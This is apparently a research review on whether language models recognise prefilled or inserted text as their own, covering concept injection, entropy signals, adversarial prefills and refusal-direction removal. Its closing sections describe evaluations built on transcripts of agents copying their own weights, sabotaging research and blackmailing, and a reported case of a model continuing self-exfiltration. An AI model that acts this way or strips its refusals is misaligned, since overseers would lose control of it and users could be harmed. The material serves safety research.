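Models also seem unlikely to report the influence of planted reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three reasoning models. Over 45,000 samples, the insertions influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it.

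These results are hard to reconcile with Opus 4.5 catching 95% of altered reasoning, but the tests had little in common. Opus was given a visible block of deliberation about a trivial choice, where a long argument for the wrong option stands out. Napa and colleagues tested models on technical reasoning in its normal place, where one competent trace may read much like another. The models differed too. The open models in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also performed at chance, and Napa and colleagues could not test the leading closed models, which they suspect would do best, because those models don't accept prefilled reasoning. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the newest model Wang and colleagues tested, and newer models may well do better than any of these.

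Napa and colleagues also compared how well each model spotted changes to its own reasoning and to another model's. A model that knows its own manner of reasoning should spot changes to its own traces more easily. None of the four models showed a significant difference, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on other models' traces. The models noticed little, and what they did notice was reasoning that looked wrong, regardless of which model had produced it.

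## What inside a model marks text as its own?

When a model denies writing an out-of-place word, it seems to compare the word with activations it computed before the word appeared. A more automatic signal is that post-trained models are more certain about what comes next when they are continuing their own text. Both signals depend on how closely the text matches what the model would have written, so neither would reveal a planted reply that the model could easily have produced itself. In some models, the assistant label also leaves an internal mark, but it does so on planted text as well.

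### A planted "bread"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models an ordinary sentence, such as one about a clock ticking loudly, and asked which word it brought to mind. Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident. The prefilled words were harmless, so a tendency to refuse harmful content can't explain these answers.

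A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and computing again which word it would have produced, or by using the activations from its first reading, which already contain some prediction of its reply. Lindsey tested which method models use by changing the activations and leaving the text the same.

Lindsey computed a pattern of activations for each of 50 words. The pattern for "bread" was the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, minus the average for 100 other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations over the sentence that came before the prefilled word. This technique, called concept injection, put the model in a state like the one it is in when it is about to talk about bread. The model was then more likely to accept the prefilled word as intended, and it made up a reason why the sentence had suggested bread.

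Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random sentence-word pairs, comparing injection of the matching word with injection of a different word and with no injection. The model disavowed the prefill least often when the matching word was injected. Injecting it after the prefill, during the question about the accident, had no similar effect, so the injection did not simply make the model more inclined to approve of the word. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 could still copy the sentence word for word at moderate injection strengths, which suggests that an injection does not necessarily overwrite what the model has read.

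The nine models ranged from Claude Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and smaller in many of the others, though Lindsey gives the rates only in graphs. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when Lindsey injected the word slightly past the middle layer. Injecting it about two thirds of the way through the model, at the layer that worked best in Lindsey's other introspection tests, did not produce the effect, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for different questions about itself.

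The text never changed, so the model can't be relying on the text alone. The experiment is weaker evidence for a stored intention. The activations over the sentence contain both the model's reading of the sentence and any plan for a reply, and the task was to say which word the sentence suggests. If "bread" has become part of the reading, it will also be a plausible answer for a model that works out its answer afresh. Lindsey describes these two strategies as the ends of a spectrum, and the experiment doesn't show where on it the models fall.

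Lindsey's suggested mechanism relies on attention, the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model stores a key and a value for each token at every layer, and later tokens use the keys to select which values to draw on. An attention head could match the word in the assistant's turn against a prediction stored earlier, and the strength of the match would indicate whether the word was expected. This would be useful beyond prefills, because a measure of how predictable the text has been so far helps a model predict the rest. But nobody has shown that Claude models use this mechanism.

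Even if models do make this check, it may not amount to introspection. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

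This criticism applies only partly to the "bread" experiment. Injecting an unrelated word is just as unusual as injecting the matching one, but the matching word had the larger effect, so the model must be sensitive to the match itself. But a simple comparison could produce that sensitivity without any internal representation of having intended something. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect a concept injected only while it processed the first turn. The concept could reach later turns only through the stored keys and values, so later parts of a conversation can draw on traces of an earlier internal state that the text doesn't contain.

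### Entropy and surprise

Models also respond differently to their own text when nobody asks them about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this with two quantities. Entropy is how uncertain a model is about the next token, and surprise is how unlikely it found the token that actually came:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v, \qquad S = -\log p_w.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$, and $w$ is the token that appears. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that answers "Tea" 95% of the time and "Coffee" 5% of the time has an entropy of about 0.20 nats before it answers. "Tea" then has a surprise of 0.05 nats and "Coffee" a surprise of 3.0. When a model draws tokens from its own distribution, their average surprise equals its entropy. Text from elsewhere usually has an average surprise higher than the model's entropy.

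Asvin G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The contrast was far larger in Llama 3.1 70B when they compared the model's own chat replies (median 0.02 nats) with ordinary web text (median 1.74 nats), but web text also differs from chat replies in subject, style and format.

A better comparison kept the questions the same. Llama 3.1 70B read answers to 20 questions, some its own and some by models from four other developers. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers whether they appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn or with no chat formatting, and the gap was widest in the assistant turn. Llama's answers might have been easier for any model to predict, so Asvin G. and Lindsey then had all five models read one another's answers in the assistant turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, whereas all five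 would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's if those had been the easiest for any model to predict.

The effect grew with model size, from essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters to a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which gives the three-to-four-times figure for all size classes. That figure probably includes the effects of role and type of text as well as authorship.

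The original Llama base model showed no such gap, but it was reading the post-trained model's answers rather than its own. The training stages of OLMo-3 provide a fairer test, because at each stage the model read text it had written. The table compares its entropy on that text with its entropy on other models' answers.

| OLMo-3 32B after | In the assistant turn | In the user turn or without chat formatting |
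|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About the same | About the same |
| Imitation of example answers | Lower | Higher |
| Preference training | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

Preference training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, extended the effect beyond the assistant turn. The last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check, widened the effect further.

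Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret these results as a shift from simulation toward enaction, but they also offer a plainer explanation. Training on assistant turns makes a model more confident when predicting those turns, so its own replies contain few surprising tokens. A run of unsurprising tokens then makes the model more certain about the next one. Even the Llama base model grew more certain over a long passage when sampling favored its most likely tokens. On this account, the model's entropy is low because it is continuing predictable text, which doesn't require it to treat that text as something it did.

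### One unlikely word

To measure how surprise affects entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text, appended one of twenty possible next tokens and recorded the new entropy $H'$. The tokens ranged from the most likely to much less likely ones. With $\Delta H = H' - H$, the results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

The fraction on the right is how much more surprising the token was than expected, relative to the model's entropy. The slope $a$ is how strongly the model reacts to that excess. The constant $\beta$ is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

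The paper doesn't print the fitted values, so suppose that $a = 0.1$ and $\beta = -0.2$. In the tea example, $H = 0.20$. If the answer is "Tea", the relative change is

$$0.1 \times \frac{0.05 - 0.20}{0.20} - 0.2 \approx -0.28,$$

and entropy falls to about 0.14 nats. If the answer is "Coffee", the change is

$$0.1 \times \frac{3.0 - 0.20}{0.20} - 0.2 = 1.2,$$

and entropy rises to 0.44 nats, a little over twice its starting value. The model would be less sure how to go on after "Coffee".

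The formula has no term for authorship, so a planted answer changes entropy exactly as it would if the model had given it.

The slope was similar in all three conditions: the post-trained model on chat prompts, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. The constant was strongly negative on chat prompts and close to zero in the other two conditions. So in a chat, the post-trained model becomes more certain even after a token that is only as likely as expected. The chat and web texts also differed in content, so the chat format may not be the only reason.

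Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether the model's internal record of surprise causes these changes. They found the activation patterns that accompany low and high surprise and pushed the model toward them. The high-surprise patterns raised entropy, and the low-surprise patterns lowered it. The model also has an easily read internal representation of entropy itself, but pushing it across almost a full nat changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats.

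Surprise may not be the whole explanation. When Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's turns in a conversation with another model's, the same post-trained model represented entropy and surprise along almost unrelated directions, even though the format was identical. This suggests something about on-policy text changes the model's internal state more broadly. But the replacement text came from a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters, so the change might partly reflect the text's quality or style.

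### Changing the verdict after the reply

A post-trained model seems to settle on a topic before it writes its first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as one to think of a food, and collected 50 answers to each. In every case the post-trained model's choices were much more concentrated than the base model's. The researchers then prefilled the opening of an answer about a specific topic, such as haggis. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a reply that could otherwise have been about any food. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for the post-trained model, but the abstract and the graph both show higher entropy.)

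Researchers could use the same pairs of requests to test how the model reports a prefill when asked. Suppose the system prompt tells Llama to answer and then judge whether someone else wrote the opening words of its answer. The user asks Llama to think of a food, and a researcher prefills "Haggis is". Llama finishes the answer and correctly gives the verdict "prefilled".

Asvin G. and Lindsey then reran the example with one change. They let Llama finish its answer. Just before it began to judge that answer, they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's words with those from a run in which the user had asked for a description of haggis. They left the keys and values for the reply unchanged. Llama now answered "not prefilled".

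They tried this on the five topics for which short prefills reliably triggered detection. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement and fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, chemical elements.

The experiment also worked in reverse. Llama answered the open request with a food of its own choosing and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced its keys and values with those from the haggis request, it reported a prefill that had not happened. This produced false reports on all eight topics, though the replacement did not always start at the same point. Starting at the first token of the reply worked on only five topics.

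The timing of the late replacement distinguishes this verdict from the entropy signal. The model had already processed the whole reply by then, so any effect of surprise on its entropy during the reply had already occurred. If the verdict only reflected a signal from that earlier period, the replacement should not have changed it, but it did. The model seems instead to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

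Asvin G. and Lindsey found further evidence for this by splitting the effect of the replacement into two parts, one along the model's directions for entropy and surprise and one outside them. The part outside those directions reproduced the full effect on its own, while the part along them left the verdict unchanged. A model can therefore react to a prefill without reporting it, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models often resist planted text they don't flag.

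It is less clear what the model compares the reply with. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that the model stores its intended topic at the user's tokens. But the replacement keys and values came from a request that named haggis, so they changed the stored question as well as any intention. A model could call an answer about pizza suspicious just because it doesn't fit a question about haggis. Lindsey's "bread" experiment is better on this point because it added a concept without switching to another request. A stronger replacement test would use two runs with the same wording but different planned topics.

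The evidence is also narrow. It comes from eight pairs of simple requests and one model from 2024, and the other entropy results come mostly from models of similar age. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose context mixes their own words with documents and tool outputs. They also say they don't know how a model detects whether text is on-policy. It might use style, character, stored plans or some mixture.

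### Whose text counts as the Assistant's

Low entropy is not enough to make a model claim a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a companion paper by Asvin G., Llama 3.1 70B had very low entropy on well-known passages such as the Declaration of Independence but almost never claimed to have written them. It claimed its own one-sentence news summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. It claimed a base model's summaries about as confidently, so its answers may reflect whether it could have written a text rather than whether it did.

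The model also sometimes failed to recognize its own text when it had written in character. Asvin G. had Llama write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and a pirate. In its normal role as the Assistant, Llama identified the librarian's summaries as its own with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. When told to be a particular character, it usually identified that character's summaries as its own. The model apparently recognizes a character's way of writing, as the simulator view predicts.

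For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the best predictor of whether the model would claim a text as its own was how much more certain it was on that text when playing the character than when playing the Assistant. Asvin G. also tried each of the 22 characters as the standard of comparison in place of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the three best standards for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. Asvin G. suggests that the model compares how likely the text is under two possible authors, the current character and the Assistant. The evidence is correlational, and there was no comparable standard for the Assistant's own judgments.

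Pushing Llama's activations along a direction related to entropy raised its average claim rate to 0.99 for both its own and human summaries, or lowered it to 0.05 for both. Entropy-related activity can therefore influence an explicit answer about authorship, even though it had no effect on the verdict about prefills. The tasks differed, however, because here the model judged a summary that the user showed it. A push that makes a model claim everything is also weak evidence of how it normally tells texts apart. Most of the effect came from changing the tokens before the summary, and Asvin G. could not identify the mechanism despite considerable effort.

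### The mark of the label

In some models, the role label itself affects the internal activations. Besides asking models who had written a message, Li and colleagues compared the activations that the same message produced under each label. In 13 of their 25 models, the activations for the user and system versions were more like each other than like those for the assistant version. All seven models that answered that they had written the assistant version were among these 13. If the two properties were unrelated, that would happen about four times in a thousand.

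Li and colleagues also tested whether the mark causes models to claim a message as their own. They used six of the seven models, one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, and swapped the values along them. Given the user version's values, the models claimed at most 7% of the assistant messages. The reverse swap made them claim user messages more often, though by widely varying amounts. The models could still report the last number in a message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not damaged them generally.

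The edits also affected behavior when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of one message claimed to have chosen a secret number. If the model appeared to have written that message, it should wait for a guess. Otherwise, it should make one. In models that could play the game reliably, changing the mark could change which role they took, and any effect was in the expected direction.

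Because this mark follows the label, not the author, it helps explain why a model may accept a planted turn by default. The mark may be partly a response to formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template adds an empty reasoning section to assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed that section and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability that it claimed the message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The gpt-oss models kept most of their claims when the researchers hid the extra formatting, so formatting can't explain the mark in every model.

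Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lack the mark, so training must contribute to it. Li and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a model has to distinguish its own actions from everything else in its context, but they haven't compared models before and after such training.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also carry information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to tell machine-written news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared classifiers of this kind with the answers of six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions when judging whether German texts were by a person or an AI. The classifiers separated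 the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written.

Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering $d'$ by 0.34. Laubrock used $d'$ to measure how well a judge tells two groups apart, regardless of any bias toward one answer. It is zero if the judge can't tell them apart and negative if the judge gets them backwards. In two models with checkpoints from several training stages, Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint to another to find where the change took effect. From the middle layers on, the change was in the activations after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, and not in those for the text itself.

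Judging whether an AI wrote a text is different from judging whether one wrote it oneself, but a model can fail at both on the same text. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages AI-written, respectively. The test was unusually hard because they had written the messages to sound like ordinary people. Still, the gap between activations and answers means that a model that accepts every planted turn may have internal evidence against some of them. Getting a model to use such evidence can be difficult. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's training data, its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages.

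## Does a model disown a response because it did not write it, or because it is harmful?

The open-weight models that researchers have tested disown a response mostly because it is harmful. When a prefill starts a harmful response and someone later asks the model whether it meant that response, its denial usually resembles a late refusal. Harm doesn't explain every denial, though, because Google's Gemma models also disown harmless text that doesn't fit the conversation.

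A model may disown a harmful response because it is harmful or because the model did not write it, so such a denial is harder to interpret than one in Lindsey's experiment, which used the harmless word "bread".

### Ten models and two questions

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave 1,085 harmful requests to ten models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every request once normally and once with a prefill that began a compliant answer. The researchers then asked Lindsey's question, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" In separate runs, they asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?"

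A small classifier sorted the replies. A reply counts as a claim if the model says it meant the response or, for the second question, if it denies tampering. The claim rate is the share of replies that are claims, and the recognition gap is the difference between two claim rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{ordinary response}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefilled response}).$$

The main results cover only the requests where the prefill changed a safety classifier's verdict on the response, roughly 300 to 500 per model. On these, Qwen3-14B claimed 86.8% of its ordinary responses and 12.7% of its prefilled ones. This gap of 74.1 points was the largest among the ten models.

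On average, the ten models claimed 25.3% of their prefilled responses (an earlier version of the paper gives 27.3%). That may sound as if they caught three quarters of the insertions, but they also claimed only about 48% of their ordinary responses. If half of all responses are prefilled, a denial raises the chance that a given one is prefilled from 50% to just

$$\frac{0.747}{0.747 + 0.52} \approx 59\%.$$

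Llama 3.2 3B claimed 6.6% of its prefilled responses and only 14.5% of its ordinary ones, so it disowned most responses of both kinds. Gemma 3 4B claimed its prefilled responses more often than its ordinary ones.

If a denial counts as detecting an insertion, balanced accuracy is $(1+\Delta)/2$, which gives Qwen3-14B 87%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 68% on inserted reasoning in Wang and colleagues' test with harmless questions. It would be surprising if a small open model were so much better at recognizing its own words. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-14B disowns responses because they are harmful. Ordinary responses to harmful requests are mostly safe, often because they are refusals, while the prefilled responses in this comparison are mostly harmful. A model that claimed every safe response and disowned every harmful one would therefore have a gap of nearly 100 points, even if it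 could not tell which responses it had written.

The remaining requests, where the prefill did not change the safety verdict, support this explanation. Someone else had still written the opening, but Qwen3-14B's gap was only 18.3 points, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 42.2 to 11.1. Llama 3.1 8B's gap shrank less, from 34.3 to 23.1.

### The reasons models give

Nguyen and colleagues drew up eight categories of reasons from a sample of the denials and had another model sort all of the roughly 6,800 into them. In each family, just over half of the denials fell into a single category. The Llama models cited their policies or ethical guidelines, the Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety programming, and the Qwen models said only that they had not intended the response. Nearly a quarter of the Qwen denials recast the response as hypothetical.

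None of the eight categories covers denials that attribute the words to someone else, and fewer than one denial in 200 fell outside the categories. This is partly because the question asks only whether the model meant the response or whether it was an accident. But the models were not restricted to those two answers, and one that had detected words it did not write could have mentioned them.

In some denials, the model still accepts that it wrote the response. Gemma 3 4B called one response an accident and explained, "My programming sometimes defaults to providing information." Qwen3-8B said it hadn't meant to attribute a passage to a published novel, because the passage was "an original creation by me".

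One Llama 3.1 8B reply in the policy category refuses the earlier request instead of answering the question. The model says it cannot provide information about illegal or harmful activities and asks whether it can help with anything else. Yet when Qwen3-4B similarly replied that it does not create inappropriate content, the classifier counted the reply as a claim. The classifier agreed well with human raters overall, but borderline replies like these make differences of a few points hard to interpret.

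### The question about tampering

Nguyen and colleagues got very different answers when they asked models about tampering rather than intent. Across all 1,085 requests, Qwen3-14B disowned 58% of its prefilled responses when asked whether it had meant them, but acknowledged tampering in only 0.1%. The other Qwen models also almost always denied tampering, whether or not their responses had been prefilled.

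Two models did somewhat better. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 97.5% of its ordinary responses and 83.4% of its prefilled ones as untampered, and for Gemma 3 12B the figures were 88.3% and 70.9%. Gemma 3 27B did worse than chance on the largest of the four benchmarks, where it flagged its ordinary responses as tampered with more often than its prefilled ones.

The Qwen models' answers make more sense as a reaction to the wording of the questions than as a sign that they knew someone had inserted text. If they had disowned responses because they knew this, the question about tampering should have been easier, since it describes what happened. A question about an accident lets a model apologize for harmful content, whereas one about tampering calls for an unusual accusation. Training models to answer the accident question correctly improved their answers to that question but not to the one about tampering.

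Changing the assistant's personality removed most of the signal. In a further test on five models, the researchers used a system prompt that described the assistant as gullible and quick to assume it was mistaken, without mentioning authorship. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B still denied tampering at least 99.9% of the time. But on the question about intent, the gap between prefilled and unprefilled responses fell to 2.7 points in Gemma 3 12B and to about zero or slightly below in the other four models. Llama 3.1 8B now claimed to have intended only about 8% of its responses, prefilled or not. If the models were drawing on knowledge of who wrote a response, their answers should not depend so heavily on the assistant's personality.

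### Removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction in the activations that controls refusal. If $r$ is that direction, with length 1, and $h$ is the model's activation vector, then removing it means replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r.$$

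The new vector has no component along $r$, and the model largely stops refusing.

Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to have this effect throughout. Someone else still wrote the opening of each prefilled response, so the gap should have remained if the models disowned responses because they recognized words they had not written, and disappeared if their denials were late refusals.

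The gap fell to near zero in all six models on the requests where the prefill had changed the verdict. The table shows the gap in points over all requests. By that measure, Qwen3-32B had almost no gap to begin with. The last column shows the average result for ten random directions, which the researchers removed in the same way.

| Model | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
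|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1 | 3.0 | not reported |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

The edit also made the models answer far more harmful requests without a prefill, so their ordinary responses became more like their prefilled ones. This alone could have closed the gap in claim rates, but if the models had still objected to harmful content, they would have disowned more of their ordinary responses. Instead, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the claim rate for prefilled responses rose by about 32 points, to roughly the rate for ordinary ones. These models seem to have stopped objecting to harmful responses, regardless of who started them.

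Gemma 3 12B's claim rates for both kinds of response instead fell to about 18%, so it now disowned even more of them. The researchers could not find a direction in any Gemma model that controlled refusal without also disturbing answers to harmless requests, so the Gemma results are hard to interpret.

A more serious difficulty is that removing a random direction closed much of the gap in four of the five models that had a gap, even though scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. In Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction worked as well as removing the refusal direction, and the model then claimed 85% of its ordinary responses and 88% of its prefilled ones. Whatever makes Qwen3-14B disown harmful responses is apparently easy to disrupt. In the other four models, removing the refusal direction brought the gap closer to zero than removing any of the ten random directions did. The contrast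 was clearest in Gemma 3 27B, but the refusal direction itself was unreliable in that model.

Removing one direction may also affect more than the refusal of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that models refuse for different reasons, including that the request is incomplete or impossible to answer. Each set had its own direction, but the directions shared a substantial common component.

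The experiment also does not show that the edited models stopped recognizing the responses as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that recognizing harm and refusing are partly separate. A model without its refusal direction may therefore still recognize that a response is harmful, and have lost only the tendency to apologize for it or refuse.

The refusal direction also does not seem to be part of a general ability to monitor the model's own states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing it from Gemma 3 27B raised the model's detection of concepts injected into its activations from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The paper's explanation is that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, the refusal direction encourages denial in both experiments, including when a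 model wrongly says it has no injected thought, and this denial happens to be right when the model says it did not mean a prefilled response.

Lindsey likewise suggests that some of the Claude models' apparent introspection may depend on processes that have nothing to do with introspection.

### A harmless opening

Nguyen and colleagues separated harm from insertion more directly by replacing the harmful opening with a harmless one of the same length. The model itself had written the new opening, but it was unrelated to the user's request. A model that disowns only harmful content should claim these responses as often as its ordinary ones.

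Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did that. Their gaps for the harmless openings were within one point of zero, compared with 22 and 42 points for the harmful ones. The Gemma models had larger gaps for the harmless openings than for the harmful ones, both in Gemma 3 12B (16.5 points versus 10.1) and in Gemma 3 27B (34.2 versus 13.1). Llama 3.1 8B fell in between.

The Gemma result is the study's best evidence that something other than harm can make a model disown a response, but it is not evidence that Gemma can identify who wrote the text. Gemma had written the irrelevant opening itself, so the style would not have been unfamiliar. It probably disowned the response because the opening did not fit the request, a mismatch that would look like an accident to anyone reading the conversation. Lindsey's injection experiments showed that Claude models do more than reread the text when they disown an unrelated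 word, but Nguyen and colleagues did not run this kind of test on Gemma.

### How to read a denial in each family

In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, a denial mostly indicates that the response is harmful. In the two larger Gemma models, a denial is only weak evidence that the response is harmful or out of place, because they also disowned more than half of their ordinary responses. Llama 3.1 8B seems to react to both, though many of its denials are simply refusals. Behavior also varies with size within a family. Llama 3.3 70B disowned about 70% of its responses with or without a prefill, so its denials are almost uninformative. Qwen3-32B claimed about 86% either way.

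Models do not always disown harmful responses. Qwen3-32B claimed 47.3% of the harmful prefilled responses as its own, and Gemma 3 4B claimed 75.2%. Nguyen and colleagues rightly conclude from results like these that a denial is more than a sign that the model would normally have refused the request. But a denial could still be a delayed refusal, which may be less reliable than an immediate one because the follow-up question is not itself harmful. They acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a delayed refusal from a separate ability to introspect.

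Even without these confounds, "I did not mean that" would be weak evidence of authorship because it is about intention. People say it about words they know they spoke, and a model can say it about any harmful response, including one it wrote. A better test would compare harmful responses that a model wrote without a prefill with equally harmful ones that began with a prefill. If the model disowned only the prefilled responses, harm alone could not explain the difference.

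## How far do these experiments describe turns a model really wrote?

An experiment with inserted text is a good guide to natural behavior only if the model could plausibly have written that text in the same situation. An inserted message has the same effect as a genuine one if the two are identical. But researchers often insert text because the model would rarely write it, and such text can differ from the model's own in ways that change the result.

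Let $h$ be a possible history and $B$ the behavior of interest. The chance of seeing $B$ in ordinary use is

$$P(B) = \sum_h P(h)\, P(B \mid h).$$

An experiment with inserted text fixes one $h$ and measures $P(B \mid h)$, so it gives no information about $P(h)$, how often the model would reach that point on its own.

The accuracy experiments use turns closer to what a model would really write than the refusal experiments do. A model could easily have produced a wrong running total itself, since it is only a number, so self-conditioning probably occurs after real mistakes too. A safety-trained model would almost never write the compliant opening of a harmful answer, so prefilling one shows what an attacker can achieve but gives little evidence of how the model behaves without prefilling.

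### Transcripts of serious misbehavior

Some safety evaluations give a model a history of misbehavior and check whether the model continues to misbehave. Wang and colleagues ran one with 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents misbehaving, for example by copying their own weights to an outside server, sabotaging research or taking data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism until they passed. The researchers cut each transcript just before a late act of misbehavior, presented the earlier turns as the tested model's own, and had the model write one more message.

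Recent models mostly stopped misbehaving. About 94% of GPT-5.2's continuations were free of misbehavior, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Models less often admitted that anything had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at about 48% of cases, and most models did so in less than 10%.

A well-behaved model should stop misbehaving regardless of who began it, but a badly behaved model could also pass this test by recognizing planted histories and stopping only in those. Wang and colleagues therefore asked the model after each continuation whether the earlier messages were its own or inserted. Opus 4.5 labeled them as inserted in 88% of the transcripts.

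That figure is not a clean detection rate, because the researchers had no transcripts of serious misbehavior that Opus had really written. If Opus would wrongly disown a share $f$ of those, its balanced accuracy would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.88 + (1 - f)\big],$$

which is 94% if $f$ is zero and 50%, or pure chance, if $f$ is also 0.88. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that such transcripts are hard to obtain.

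In the plainly worded test, Opus 4.5 scored exactly 50% on harmless agent tasks that were counterparts of the misbehaving transcripts. Whatever led Opus to disown the misbehaving transcripts was apparently missing from the harmless ones. It could have been the misbehavior itself or the way Gemini wrote those transcripts, since real models had worked through the harmless tasks.

The other result suggests that misbehavior isn't the whole explanation. The researchers repeated their preference test with 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality, and planted reasoning that led toward the answer Opus would normally reject. Opus resisted far more often than on the harmless questions (86.8% of the time, up from 48.7%), but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. It blamed the question or treated the planted text as its own mistake. After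 one planted answer it wrote, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree." So objectionable content alone doesn't always make Opus disown a text, although a long record of an agent stealing its own weights is much more extreme than a wrong answer about morality.

### What a low rate of misbehavior can hide

A toy calculation, in which the number of bad continuations is invented, shows how far noticing the insertion can distort the overall result. Suppose a model disowns 88 of 100 transcripts and accepts the other 12 as its own. It continues the misbehavior in three, all of them among the 12 it accepted. Then

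$$P(\text{bad}) = \underbrace{0.12 \times \tfrac{3}{12}}_{\text{accepted}} + \underbrace{0.88 \times 0}_{\text{disowned}} = 0.03.$$

The headline rate is 3%, but the rate among accepted transcripts is 25%. The second figure may be a much better estimate of what the model would do after really misbehaving.

The 25% would also be an uncertain estimate. With only 12 transcripts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. The accepted transcripts may also be the ones with the subtlest misbehavior, which a model could continue without detecting that anything was wrong. Because the question about authorship comes after the continuation, a model that has just continued a plan may be more likely to claim the plan as its own. Still, if an evaluator reports only the 3%, readers cannot see the problem.

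Believing it has already started an action can make a model more likely to continue. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which Wang and colleagues cite, Anthropic reported that once the model believed it had started copying itself out of the company's control, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to a user who happened to be a past instance of the model.

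### Inserted text can have too little effect

Experiments that use inserted text can also underestimate effects that depend on the model having written the words itself, such as the bias Khullar and colleagues found mainly in models rating their own code.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar problem inside a model's reasoning. They used scenarios in which a model with access to private information can blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They tried to discourage this by inserting sentences into the model's reasoning, such as ones that expressed doubt or raised an ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, generated by another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For comparison, the researchers had the model continue its own reasoning many times from the same point and selected continuations that expressed the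 intended meaning.

The three kinds of off-policy sentence changed the rates of blackmail and reporting very little. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behavior. A researcher who had tried only handwritten doubts might have concluded that doubt does not affect these models' behavior.

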